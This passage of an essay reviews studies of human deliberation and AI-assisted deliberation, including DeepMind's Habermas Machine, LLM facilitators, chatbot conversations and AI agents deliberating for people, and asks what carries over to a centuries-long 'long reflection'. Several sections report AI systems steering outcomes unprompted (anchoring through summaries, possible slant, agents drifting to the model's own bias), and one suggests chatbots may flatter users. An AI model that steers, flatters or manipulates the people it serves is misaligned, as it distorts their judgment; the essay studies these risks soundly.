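Most of these assemblies dissolved once they had reported, so it is unclear whether their members still held the same views a year later. The best evidence on persistence comes from America in One Room, the 2019 weekend deliberation that brought Democrats and Republicans closer on most of the questions that divided them. For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020 and around the presidential election that November.

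Each person's score is the average of their answers on the 26 most polarized proposals, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows participants' average scores by subject.

| Subject | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
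| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants retained 29 per cent of their shift on immigration and 16 per cent of their shift on foreign policy. Almost all of the change on health care lasted, though the pandemic could have influenced opinions on that subject by itself. Once the researchers subtracted changes in the control group, the long-term effects on policy views appeared to vanish. The warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded.

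Voting intentions looked very different. In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants and 44.6 per cent of controls planned to vote for Joe Biden. About 91 per cent of participants named one of the two main candidates, compared with 86 per cent of controls. The difference in support for Biden was concentrated among people whose policy views had started near the centre or slightly to the left, especially those without a college degree.

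Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Ten months later, participants followed the campaign more closely than controls and were more likely to think their own political opinions worth listening to. They had also become better at saying which party controlled each house of Congress, though not immediately after the event. The researchers estimated that the event raised the chance of voting by about 2.5 percentage points through closer attention to the campaign, and by about one point through each of the other two changes. These three changes had no clear effect on the choice of candidate, but the leftward shift over the weekend raised the chance of supporting Biden by about 1.8 points.

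The 15-point gap probably overstates the weekend's effect. Before it began, participants were already more liberal than the controls, by about a third of a point on the policy scale, and fewer of them were Republicans. The researchers show that these differences stayed stable as people dropped out of the surveys, so dropout did not create the gap. A model that allowed for participants' initial views, party and background still underestimated support for Biden among participants in the middle of the scale, so something seems to have changed. The researchers attribute only 1.8 points of the gap to the weekend's policy shift, and that estimate assumes nothing unmeasured affected both the shift and the later vote.

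The evidence for greater engagement is stronger, since it agrees with earlier research by John Gastil and colleagues, who found that people became more likely to vote after serving on a jury that reached a verdict. Fournier and colleagues, however, found that members of the assemblies they studied became better informed and more interested in politics, but not better citizens in other respects.

### Why a return to old views is ambiguous

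Fishkin and colleagues are not troubled by the reversal of policy views. They attribute it to fading memories, people's return to their usual friends and media, and the unusually bitter 2020 campaign. They believe a public consultation should report what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that changing their minds back later does not undermine that judgment.

This defence assumes that arguments caused the original change. Suppose a participant moved from 7 to 5 on admitting fewer refugees and was back at 7 by the following summer. She may have learned good reasons over the weekend and then forgotten them, in which case the view she gave in Dallas was closer to her full-consideration attitude. Or she may have moved to 5 because she liked her group and did not want to think of herself as harsh, and returned to her own opinion once the group was gone. In that case the move to 5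 was drift, and her return to 7 corrected it. She may also have met new and relevant arguments during the campaign, in which case neither explanation fits.

The surveys don't show why the changes in participants' policy views faded. Goodwill towards the other party faded too, as one would expect if friendly company had supported those changes, but a hostile campaign could have undone each separately. Participants' knowledge of who ran Congress grew, but that doesn't show whether they still remembered the arguments about refugees.

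An experiment could better separate forgetting from social influence. Several months after a deliberation, researchers could randomly divide the participants whose views had returned to where they started. Some would privately reread the balanced arguments, and others would learn only how their old group had answered at the end of the weekend. If the arguments restored the changed view and the group's answers did not, forgetting would be the more likely explanation. The opposite result would point to social influence. Researchers should also give the same material to people who had never attended, to measure how much it changes views on its own.

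Views that last are not necessarily sounder. Members of a year-long assembly may hold on to its conclusion because they defended it in public or are still friends with other members. For an irreversible decision, organisers could survey members privately at the end of the deliberation and again after several months back in ordinary life, and require the same conclusion both times. If the results differed, organisers could postpone the decision until members had met again to discuss why.

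## Adding AI to the discussion

Trained moderators, private surveys and repeated meetings take staff time, and a reflection involving billions of people would need more staff than anyone could train. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could do some of this work. Researchers have tried using them to draft common statements, facilitate discussions, talk with people one to one, and deliberate with each other as stand-ins for people. In each role, the software could influence a group's conclusion in a different way.

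### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Google DeepMind built the best-known drafter and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants never spoke to one another. They dealt only with the machine, like parties in separate rooms with a mediator walking between them. For each question, they went through five steps:

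1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging from that person's written opinion. The system combines the predictions as if it were counting a ranked-choice election.
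4. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves, then write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine revises the statement in response. Participants rank the new versions and choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in step 3 contributed most to the machine's success, but in it the machine predicts people's preferences before asking for them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that such predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. People over 65 were also underrepresented in the training data. Participants still vote on the finalists, which limits the effect of wrong predictions, but they can't vote for a draft the machine has already discarded.

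To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators were not professionals, but they received training and a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators' statements were shorter (105 words on average, against 126), but participants still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

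### How participants' opinions moved

The machine was built only to write statements people would endorse, but their opinions changed too. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion where everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

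Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so something about the common statement seems to have increased agreement. The AI may not have been the cause, because views converged about as much in rounds where participants had preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's.

People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. This is group polarization if the group's average starts on the majority's side, as it usually will. The shift happened even though the revised statements gave minorities extra weight. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average. An analysis of the text estimated their weight at 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after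 criticism.

The machine's wording may also have replaced some of the participants' own. In two thirds of the rounds, people said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written themselves. They had spent five minutes on that paragraph, so some may have found that the statement put their own thoughts better. Others may have adopted a fluent text that left out what had made their view distinctive.

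The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people selected to match the UK population. Participants answered nine questions over three weekly sessions, and on five of the questions the researchers found some evidence that groups had moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, while opinions on Brexit did not move. The assembly had no expert testimony, so new facts could have come only from other participants, through the machine.

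A slant in the software could produce the same pattern. The researchers checked whether groups that received more statements leaning towards a position were more likely to adopt it, and found no significant relationship. This suggests that slant did not explain differences between groups, but the test would miss a slant that affected every group equally. If the software's statements for admitting asylum seekers were slightly more eloquent than those against, for example, all the groups would have been influenced in the same direction. A stronger test would randomly assign groups to two versions of the software trained by different teams, much as organisers could test a briefing by commissioning a rival version.

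### Agreement as a target

Some critics object to the machine's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion organised around consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views through communication. The paper also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, target and voting method builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for.

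Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse a statement they don't entirely agree with because they believe the process was fair. But the machine is trained to produce statements that people endorse, and a vague statement may win more endorsement than a precise account of why people differ. In a later paper, the researchers accept that groups much larger than five might receive short, bland statements.

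That paper proposes handling large groups in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make it easier to notice an opinion the machine had invented.

Staging can also change which views survive. Suppose residents are seated at random, and each new statement includes a view only if at least three of the ten texts it is based on contain it. The table shows roughly what happens to two minority views.

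| Residents who hold the view | Table statements that include it | Second-stage statements that include it | Chance that the final statement includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 32% | 67% | 99.7% |

The final statement almost certainly includes the second view but not the first. If the same three-in-ten rule applied to all 1,000 opinions at once, it would include neither. The Habermas Machine doesn't follow such a crude rule, but any tendency to drop rare views or keep common ones would compound in the same way. Organisers could check for this by running the same opinions through several random seating plans and comparing the final statements.

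People who distrust AI may also stay away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They had not seen any AI output, so experience might change their minds. An assembly that advertises an AI mediator still risks losing sceptics before the first session, which would be a particular problem if the assembly were about the future of AI.

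### Facilitators that draw out hidden facts

A facilitator intervenes while people talk to each other, and hidden-profile tasks offer a clear test of whether this helps. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups, each with five decision makers. The groups had ten minutes to choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. Each person's facts favoured Myloria, but all the facts together favoured Eldoron.

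Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message asking them to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either an untrained person or OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, which messaged the group every 90 seconds. Neither facilitator had any information about the cities.

| Type of help | Extra facts shared, compared with no help | Groups in which everyone added a fact | Groups that chose Eldoron | Groups whose shared facts favoured Eldoron |
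|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 1.3 | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Only GPT-4o significantly increased the number of facts shared compared with no help. It addressed quiet people by name in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent of the human facilitators' messages. But the groups' decisions did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Part of the reason is that many groups did not choose the city their shared facts favoured. In the last column, which counts each good point as plus one and each bad point as minus one, the shared facts favoured Eldoron in 63 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o, but only 23 per cent chose it. At least 40 per cent had therefore shared enough facts to identify Eldoron as the best choice and still chose another city. Groups seem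 to have given more weight to information about Myloria, the city they had all favoured at the start.

Córdova and colleagues had more success with their hiring task, in which groups with AI facilitation found the best candidate significantly more often. Their facilitator, based on the newer GPT-5, followed the chat and intervened only when it judged that it would be useful to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

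In some groups everyone saw these messages, while in others each member received private ones. Both versions succeeded in 26 of 46 groups, compared with 15 of 46 without help. The shared facilitator drew out 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Private facilitation did not significantly increase that number, but it roughly halved how often members repeated what everyone already knew. Participants preferred the shared facilitator, and some who received private messages disliked not knowing what the others had been told.

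Arguing against an early favourite may explain why this facilitator improved decisions when GPT-4o had not, but the tasks also differed. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so once a group had pooled its facts, it only had to count those ratings. Group members also started out favouring different candidates, which gave them a reason to share what they knew.

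The scoring may also have increased the apparent benefit. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of their advantage could have come from persuading the last member to agree. That does little harm when the question has a known answer. But a facilitator that makes unanimity more likely could also put more pressure on a dissenter, and on a moral question there would be no known answer to check the group's conclusion against.

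### What the steering consisted of

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied a choice with no correct answer. Groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide money between three charities, and did this three times with different charities. Each person then privately recorded an allocation. The researchers distributed $7,200 according to the results, and groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the payout.

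The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators based on three language models. The second, with 675 people, used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared two types of facilitator against having no facilitator. One type mainly summarised, while the other followed a list of principles and intervened when it detected problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement. Groups without a facilitator already agreed closely after talking, so there was little room for improvement. But the facilitators did change where some of the money went. Average allocations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one.

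The researchers had not told either facilitator to favour any charity. After reading the transcripts, they concluded that the facilitators had often repeated participants' unusual proposals. For example, one member might suggest giving 70 per cent to one charity while the other two have only a vague idea of an even split. If the facilitator includes the 70 per cent in a summary, the group sees the number twice, the second time from an apparently neutral source, and it can act as an anchor.

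This explanation fits the research on anchoring, but it is less certain than the shift itself. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and the researchers did not vary whether the facilitator repeated numbers. An experiment could test this by having one facilitator restate people's proposals and another restate only their reasons. If the second caused no shift, organisers could have facilitators restate only reasons. Until then, they could tell facilitators to report every member's figure or none.

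Participants in the second study generally preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't support that claim. With a facilitator, the difference in how often members spoke hardly changed, and people wrote slightly fewer messages, about 14 per round instead of 15. In the first study, the facilitators based on Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote over 500 words per discussion, while the three humans together wrote little more than 100. Participants still preferred these two to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less.

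Even the participants' own ratings were mixed. After each round, they rated whether they had felt heard, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind of facilitator. An organiser who relied on a final satisfaction survey would have kept the facilitators and missed the change in the payout.

Software can manage a discussion without writing summaries. Stanford researchers built an automated moderator for online deliberative polls, including the two held with Meta. It queues speakers, limits their turns and prompts people who have been quiet. The content comes from the participants and their briefing, so the moderator has fewer opportunities to introduce an anchor. It can still influence the outcome, since a 45-second limit favours people who can make their point quickly.

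### One-to-one conversations with a chatbot

An AI system could also discuss the question with each person separately. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared the effects of such conversations with those of deliberative polls. They took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects including taxes, voting rules, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models from different companies. Three quarters discussed one group of proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The policy conversations averaged about ten minutes.

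After people talked to a chatbot, average opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant both for the questions about chatbots and for those about American politics. It did not appear among people who had talked to a chatbot about travel, so using a chatbot or answering the survey twice does not explain it.

The spread of views, measured by the standard deviation, rose by about 0.1 points on the 0 to 10 scale after the conversations but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the conversations (an estimated increase of 0.03).

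The rise in spread is weak evidence that chatbots push people's views apart. It did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so some or all of it may have come from repeating the survey. The fall in spread in the deliberative polls is also a simple before-and-after figure, and in the Meta polls, views became more alike even among people who didn't deliberate. It is more informative that the parties did not move closer together, because bringing opposing sides together is one of the main things deliberative polls seem to do.

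Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. A simpler possibility is that a person talking to a chatbot never meets anyone from the other side, so two people who disagree may each learn good arguments without ever answering each other. An experiment could separate these explanations by having some people talk to a chatbot instructed to make the best case for the opposing view, and others talk to an actual opponent.

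The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others. This makes it less likely that one company's product was pushing people in an unusual direction. But if the models share a bias, switching products may offer little protection. And if similar systems have influenced thousands of separate conversations, agreement among the participants is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their judgments independently.

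Hewitt and colleagues don't claim that deliberative polls always give the right answer, and they advise against training models to match the polls' results. A model could move people away from a poll's result by giving them better information. If the poll's briefing was slanted, a model that reproduced the resulting shift in opinion would score well for reproducing the slant.

### AI systems that deliberate with each other

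All these methods still require people to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator does not reduce this work for participants, and explores AI representatives that would deliberate on their behalf. Such representatives could hold discussions faster and at a larger scale than people could. Whether those discussions would preserve what people care about depends on how AI systems influence one another.

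The AI agents that repeated Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment did not polarize as people do. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld and colleagues had language models debate political subjects from assigned points of view. The agents tended to move towards the underlying model's own bias, whatever position they were given. When the researchers changed that bias through further training, the agents' positions shifted with it. An AI agent representing someone could therefore start with an accurate account of that person's views and gradually stop defending them.

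Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) found in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* that language models also conformed to other agents on reasoning problems, and that the size of the majority and the length of the interaction affected how much they conformed. When agents deliberate on people's behalf, a minority's agents might concede a point that the people they represent would have kept.

A group of AI agents can develop a bias that no single agent has. For *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent games. Whole populations settled on a shared name, and could strongly favour one name even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. A small group of agents that always chose an alternative sometimes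 converted the rest. The agents didn't exchange reasons for their choices, so this is evidence about coordination rather than deliberation. But it does show that testing each representative alone would not rule out drift in the group.

*Stay Focused* (Becker et al., 2025) found that when several language models discussed a task over many turns, they often drifted away from the original problem. This was much more common on open-ended writing tasks than on tasks with a definite answer. Questions about values are also open-ended, so a group of agents could confidently answer a slightly different question from the one people had asked.

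Random assignment would be easier with AI representatives than with people. Organisers could run the same set of representatives many times with different speaking orders, groupings and underlying models. If the conclusions varied widely, organisers would know that the result depended on the procedure. If the conclusions were similar, the people represented would still need to confirm that they accepted the reasons, because all the runs might share a bias from the models' training.

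### Whether people would lose the skill

Córdova and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI facilitator might improve one discussion but leave people less able to hold the next one without it. A group that always relies on software to invite quiet members to speak may stop noticing who is quiet. The risk is greater with the Habermas Machine, whose participants never have to answer each other directly, and greater still with AI representatives, which would leave people only a report to approve. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the Habermas Machine, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

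One reply is that without AI, groups would often have no help, because trained facilitators are expensive, and people who never take part in a well-run discussion have little chance to learn from one. AI could also teach. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that an AI coach could ask people questions before the group meets and help them express their views, which might benefit people who struggle to put an argument into words. They add that people may come to trust the coach, which creates a risk of manipulation.

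The trials of AI facilitators can't settle the dispute because they measured groups while the help was available. Researchers could run several sessions with an AI facilitator, then remove it and compare the groups with others that had practised alone or with a human facilitator. If the AI-assisted groups did worse, that would suggest they had come to depend on the facilitator, while better performance would suggest they had learned from it.

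Over generations, the loss would be harder to detect, because people who had only deliberated with AI would have nothing to compare it with. Organisers could keep some groups working without AI throughout, which would preserve the skill. Any persistent difference between those groups' conclusions and everyone else's would suggest that the software was influencing the result.

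## Which findings carry over to a long, AI-supported reflection

Even the electoral reform assemblies finished within about a year. A long reflection might last for centuries, and nobody can run a trial of one first, so its designers would have to judge which results from short deliberations still apply.

### A test based on mechanisms

A finding carries over if researchers know the mechanism behind it and if the conditions that mechanism needs would still hold. Information cascades clearly meet both criteria. They require people to announce positions in turn, hear little of each other's reasons and draw sensible inferences from what they do hear. These conditions don't depend on how long the process lasts, so a cascade could start a thousand years into a reflection as easily as in a short game with coloured balls.

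The table applies the test to six findings. "Unknown" means researchers have not isolated the mechanism, or nobody can tell whether its conditions would hold.

| Finding | Mechanism | Would the conditions hold? | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups become more extreme, as in Colorado | Members pool one-sided arguments and compare themselves with each other | Yes, wherever people choose whom they talk to. New arguments may run out, but comparison need not | Likely |
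| Deliberative polls show almost no polarization or domination on average | Not isolated, because every poll combined mixed groups, moderators, briefings and no joint decision | Partly. A reflection could copy most of these features, but it must eventually decide something | Unknown |
| A first number pulls later judgments towards it, as with damages requests | It brings matching facts to mind or changes how people use the scale | Yes for amounts, such as the share of resources to leave untouched. The experiments did not test lists of moral principles | Likely for amounts, unknown for principles |
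| Groups that vote or declare preferences early discuss the evidence less well, as in jury and hidden-profile studies | People pay less attention to new facts once they know where others stand | Yes, though a long process has more chances to reopen a question | Likely |
| Researchers found no clear steering by staff in the electoral reform assemblies | Not isolated, because each assembly had only one set of teachers | Doubtful. AI advisers shared by everyone would leave fewer independent sources to check against | Unknown |
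| Changed policy views mostly faded within ten months of America in One Room | Probably forgetting, and a return to familiar friends and media | No, if everyone takes part and nobody has an outside life to return to | Unlikely |

The findings most likely to carry over are all warnings. The more reassuring findings, including that a mistaken shift may wear off, are either unlikely to carry over or too uncertain to judge. This is partly because most of the warnings come from experiments that varied one feature at a time, while most of the reassuring findings come from events that combined many features, which makes their causes harder to isolate. When a study finds no effect, the mechanism is also harder to identify, because several causes may have cancelled out.

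The table therefore doesn't show that a long reflection would go badly, because remedies can pass the test too. In a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned rules and a moderator to like-minded groups, the two together seemed to prevent polarization, and people could use the same combination in any century.

### Small pushes over many rounds

Length matters most if small effects add up. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that many small choices in a society are correlated across people and over time, so within a few decades they often add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Small effects can also add up when people repeat a deliberation many times.

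The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people hold views on a scale from 0 to 1, and something in the procedure raises the average by 0.004 every round, perhaps because the software that writes the summaries is slightly biased towards one side. After 100 rounds the average has risen by 0.4, for example from 0.5 to 0.9.

If each round instead shifts the average by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.004, the shifts partly cancel. The standard deviation of the total then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds it is 0.004 × √100 = 0.04, a tenth of the shift the steady push produced.

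An evaluator studying a single event would usually fail to detect the push. If 500 people take part and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average change is 0.2 ÷ √500, or about 0.009, which is more than twice the push. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, the evaluator would need about 19,600 participants or, with a control group, about twice that number in each group. Even the average polarization score in the 21 deliberative polls, −0.022, is more than five times the size of this push.

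Organisers could pool forty rounds with 500 new people in each. That would provide enough data, but by then the average would have moved by 0.16. Comparing the same people's latest answers with their first ones would work better. Much of the variation in individual changes is probably noise that doesn't build up, since changes of 0.2 can't keep accumulating on a scale that is only 1 wide. If so, the 0.028 shift in the average after seven rounds would be about three standard errors.

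The illustration assumes that the push keeps its size and direction, that its effect lasts from one round to the next, and that views do not reach the end of the scale. It also treats people's changes as independent, although members of a discussion group influence each other, which would make the push even harder to detect. If views settle, so that each push is 5 per cent weaker than the last, the total never exceeds 0.08. Fading would limit it even more. If people return to ordinary life between rounds and keep only 29 per cent of the accumulated shift, as participants in America in One Room did on immigration, the total levels off below 0.006. However, fading is the least likely of the six findings in the table to carry over.

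Random shifts could also add up to a large change if the process lasts long enough. With one round a year for 10,000 years and nothing to pull views back, the standard deviation of the total shift would reach 0.4, ignoring the ends of the scale. But steady pushes are the more urgent problem, and organisers have some control over them. If every group uses the same summary-writing program, it pushes them all the same way in every round. Rotating between independently built programs, as organisers might rotate the order of speakers, would make some of that push random.

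### Questions with no agreed answer

Time alone may not correct such errors. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) argues that people are bad at philosophy, overrate their ability at it, and are easily swayed by flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding arguments. Dai doubts that AI assistance would readily fix these flaws. He places his hope in the moral progress that humanity has somehow made over a very long time, and he wants to preserve the environment in which it happened.

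Progress is hard to recognise on questions of value. Even the test of randomly assigning people to two procedures assumes that each person has only one full-consideration attitude. One reader commenting on *The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts this, because everything people learn affects how they see what they learn next. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may end up with different values from someone who reads them in the opposite order, even with a perfect memory. Another reader suggests that people facing unfamiliar situations construct values rather than discover ones they already had.

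If these readers are right, two procedures could lead the same person to different conclusions without either causing drift. The first reader still thinks some paths are illegitimate. A good process should probably lead people to reject slavery and keep them out of cults, but it may not matter exactly how libertarian they become. Organisers who accept this could tolerate modest differences between the procedures' results and investigate when one procedure leads people to a conclusion that participants in the others find monstrous.

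Agreement is no easier to interpret. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker doubts that there is one great answer to find. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he points out that the classical and Christian traditions both contain attractive values, and that two thousand years of shared history have not reconciled them. MacAskill hopes that very well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Near-unanimity would be a sign of success on MacAskill's view, but on Stocker's it would be a reason to suspect that social pressure had removed differences that would have survived full consideration.

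### No unaffected public

If all of humanity takes part in a reflection, nobody is left to form a control group. Checks that suit a citizens' assembly, such as having it explain its reasons to a new random sample, would also lose much of their value, because the people sampled would have grown up within the reflection.

Hanson expects people in such a society to get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many of them to come to see it as ideal. Stocker makes a similar point about Aristotle, who may have defended slavery because his society depended on it. Philosophers in a long reflection might likewise excuse whatever their own society depended on. Stocker imagines that humanity reached a long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems. Its philosophers would then have a strong motive to conclude that those systems did not matter.

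Organisers could restore some comparison between procedures by dividing people into communities that use different ones and have little contact for long periods, though this isolation would also keep good arguments from spreading.

A record of earlier values could help too. The reader who raised the problem of reading order suggests that humanity might use the values of 2026 as a check. If almost everyone later adopts values that people in 2026 would hate, something has probably gone wrong. The same reader admits that earlier civilisations would have used this rule to keep wives obedient to their husbands. It would therefore be safer to use the record as a reason to investigate new values than as a veto on them.

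### Shared advisers and participants who may not be human

Another worry in the same comment is that people now correct each other because they have different blind spots, and that a few prolific AI systems with little variety could dominate the exchange. This could severely affect a reflection made up of many groups. Suppose 100 groups estimate the same quantity. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is a tenth of a single group's. If a shared adviser makes the errors of any two groups correlate at 0.25, it is about half of a single group's. The average is then about as accurate as that of four independent groups, and adding more groups would barely help.

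Switching to a different adviser, or to none, becomes harder if people are out of practice at deliberating. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) compare the capacities people need for deliberation to muscles, which weaken without use. Ord has said he imagined the long reflection taking place before anyone builds an AI far more capable than humans. He would prefer many narrower, safer tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. These tools still influence what people know, but they are less likely than a conversational adviser to suggest a moral conclusion.

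The verdicts in the table would need revising if AI systems took part as members. Some mechanisms would affect almost any participant. A cascade needs only members who learn from each other's announcements, and a fact that only one member knows has fewer chances to come up than a shared one, whether that member is a person or an AI. Social comparison, however, depends on a wish to look good to the group. AI agents did not polarize in a repeat of Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment, although other studies found that AI agents conform. For AI members, the verdict on polarization in like-minded groups would therefore change from "likely" to "unknown".

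MacAskill has also imagined intellectually enhanced people. A one-sided pool of arguments would have less effect on someone who already knew every argument, but greater intelligence would not necessarily remove the wish for approval. Selection by lottery would also be harder if participants were software, since anyone who could copy a participant a million times could fill the lottery pool with a single point of view.

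### Whether a reflection could stay open

Hanson and Stocker also doubt that people could reason freely under the institutions a long reflection would need. Hanson argues that only something close to a world government could prevent irreversible change for centuries. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to end it, possibly forever.

Stocker thinks it would take authoritarian institutions to stop people from breaking an agreement to wait before settling the galaxy, because whoever settled it first might gain a great deal. Once people expect someone to break the agreement, they also have less reason to wait. This could damage the discussion long before anyone left, because members who expect the process to collapse have a motive to push for an early vote. Voting early is one of the practices most likely to make a group reason badly.

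Deliberation can take place without democracy. Rethink Priorities' research review *Deliberation may improve decision-making* reports that deliberation is notably popular in China. But people who can speak openly about a question their government has put to them may not be able to question the government itself, and participants in a long reflection would need to question the institutions protecting the reflection.

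Those institutions would also limit the reflection's agenda. Stocker points out that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, yet whether to have one is the kind of decision the reflection was meant to examine. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry, draws the broader lesson from such criticism that reducing risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that it may make little sense to treat them as two separate stages.

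Ord replied to some of these objections in the comments on Dai's post. He said Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. Ord also doesn't want a formal structure. He argues that humanity has made great moral progress over three thousand years without one, and that a formal process might be more likely to get stuck. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

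This reply answers much of Hanson's criticism, since a society that still changes in most respects is less likely to become attached to standing still. It does less to reduce the danger of drift. People who organise their own conversations often choose like-minded company and have no moderator, so an informal reflection might resemble the Colorado groups more than a deliberative poll. Slow traps leave time to respond, but as the illustration shows, people are also least likely to notice a slow push unless someone has kept the first survey. The record of moral progress is encouraging but hard to use as evidence, because the people who judge it hold the values the process produced.

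Dai raises the opposite risk to Hanson's, that people might end the reflection too early because they are collectively overconfident. A rule that makes stopping difficult protects against this but increases the risk of never stopping, so organisers can't remove both risks by adjusting the required majority.

### Why short deliberations may tell us little

Even if every experiment described so far is sound, together they may not reveal much about a long reflection. To predict where a long process ends, we would need to know whether an effect keeps its direction over many rounds and how much of it survives from each round to the next. Researchers have hardly measured either. The closest they have come is Jacobs and Campbell's experiment with a point of light, in which the planted error faded after several replacements of members, contrary to what we would have predicted by assuming that effects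 simply accumulate.

The topics were different too. Participants judged damages, job candidates and public policies, and seldom discussed what is ultimately valuable. They also deliberated amid ordinary lives and urgent political disputes. Stocker argues that philosophy owes both its strengths and its weaknesses to such circumstances. Thucydides, for example, wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to last forever, but he could write it only because he lived through the war. If people reason differently when nothing is urgent, a weekend of deliberation on immigration policy is a poor model of a debate that can take a thousand years.

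### Why the evidence is still worth using

Even a vast reflection would consist mostly of small conversations. If ten billion people each addressed all the others for one minute, the speeches alone would take about 19,000 years, so people would have to talk in small groups, appoint representatives or let software summarise their views. Findings from experiments on how a group of five or twelve shares facts and responds to a majority would then apply to the parts of the process, but not to how those parts would combine.

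History and philosophy are also weaker sources of evidence about procedure. History covers long periods, but we can't repeat the debate over abolishing slavery with a different speaking order to see what changes. Philosophers can describe ideal reflection without knowing whether real people would come close to it. Experiments can at least show that one procedure distorts a discussion more than another. At the AmericaSpeaks meetings, where people were randomly seated affected what they believed by the end of a single day. Anyone who thinks more time would remove that influence needs to explain how.

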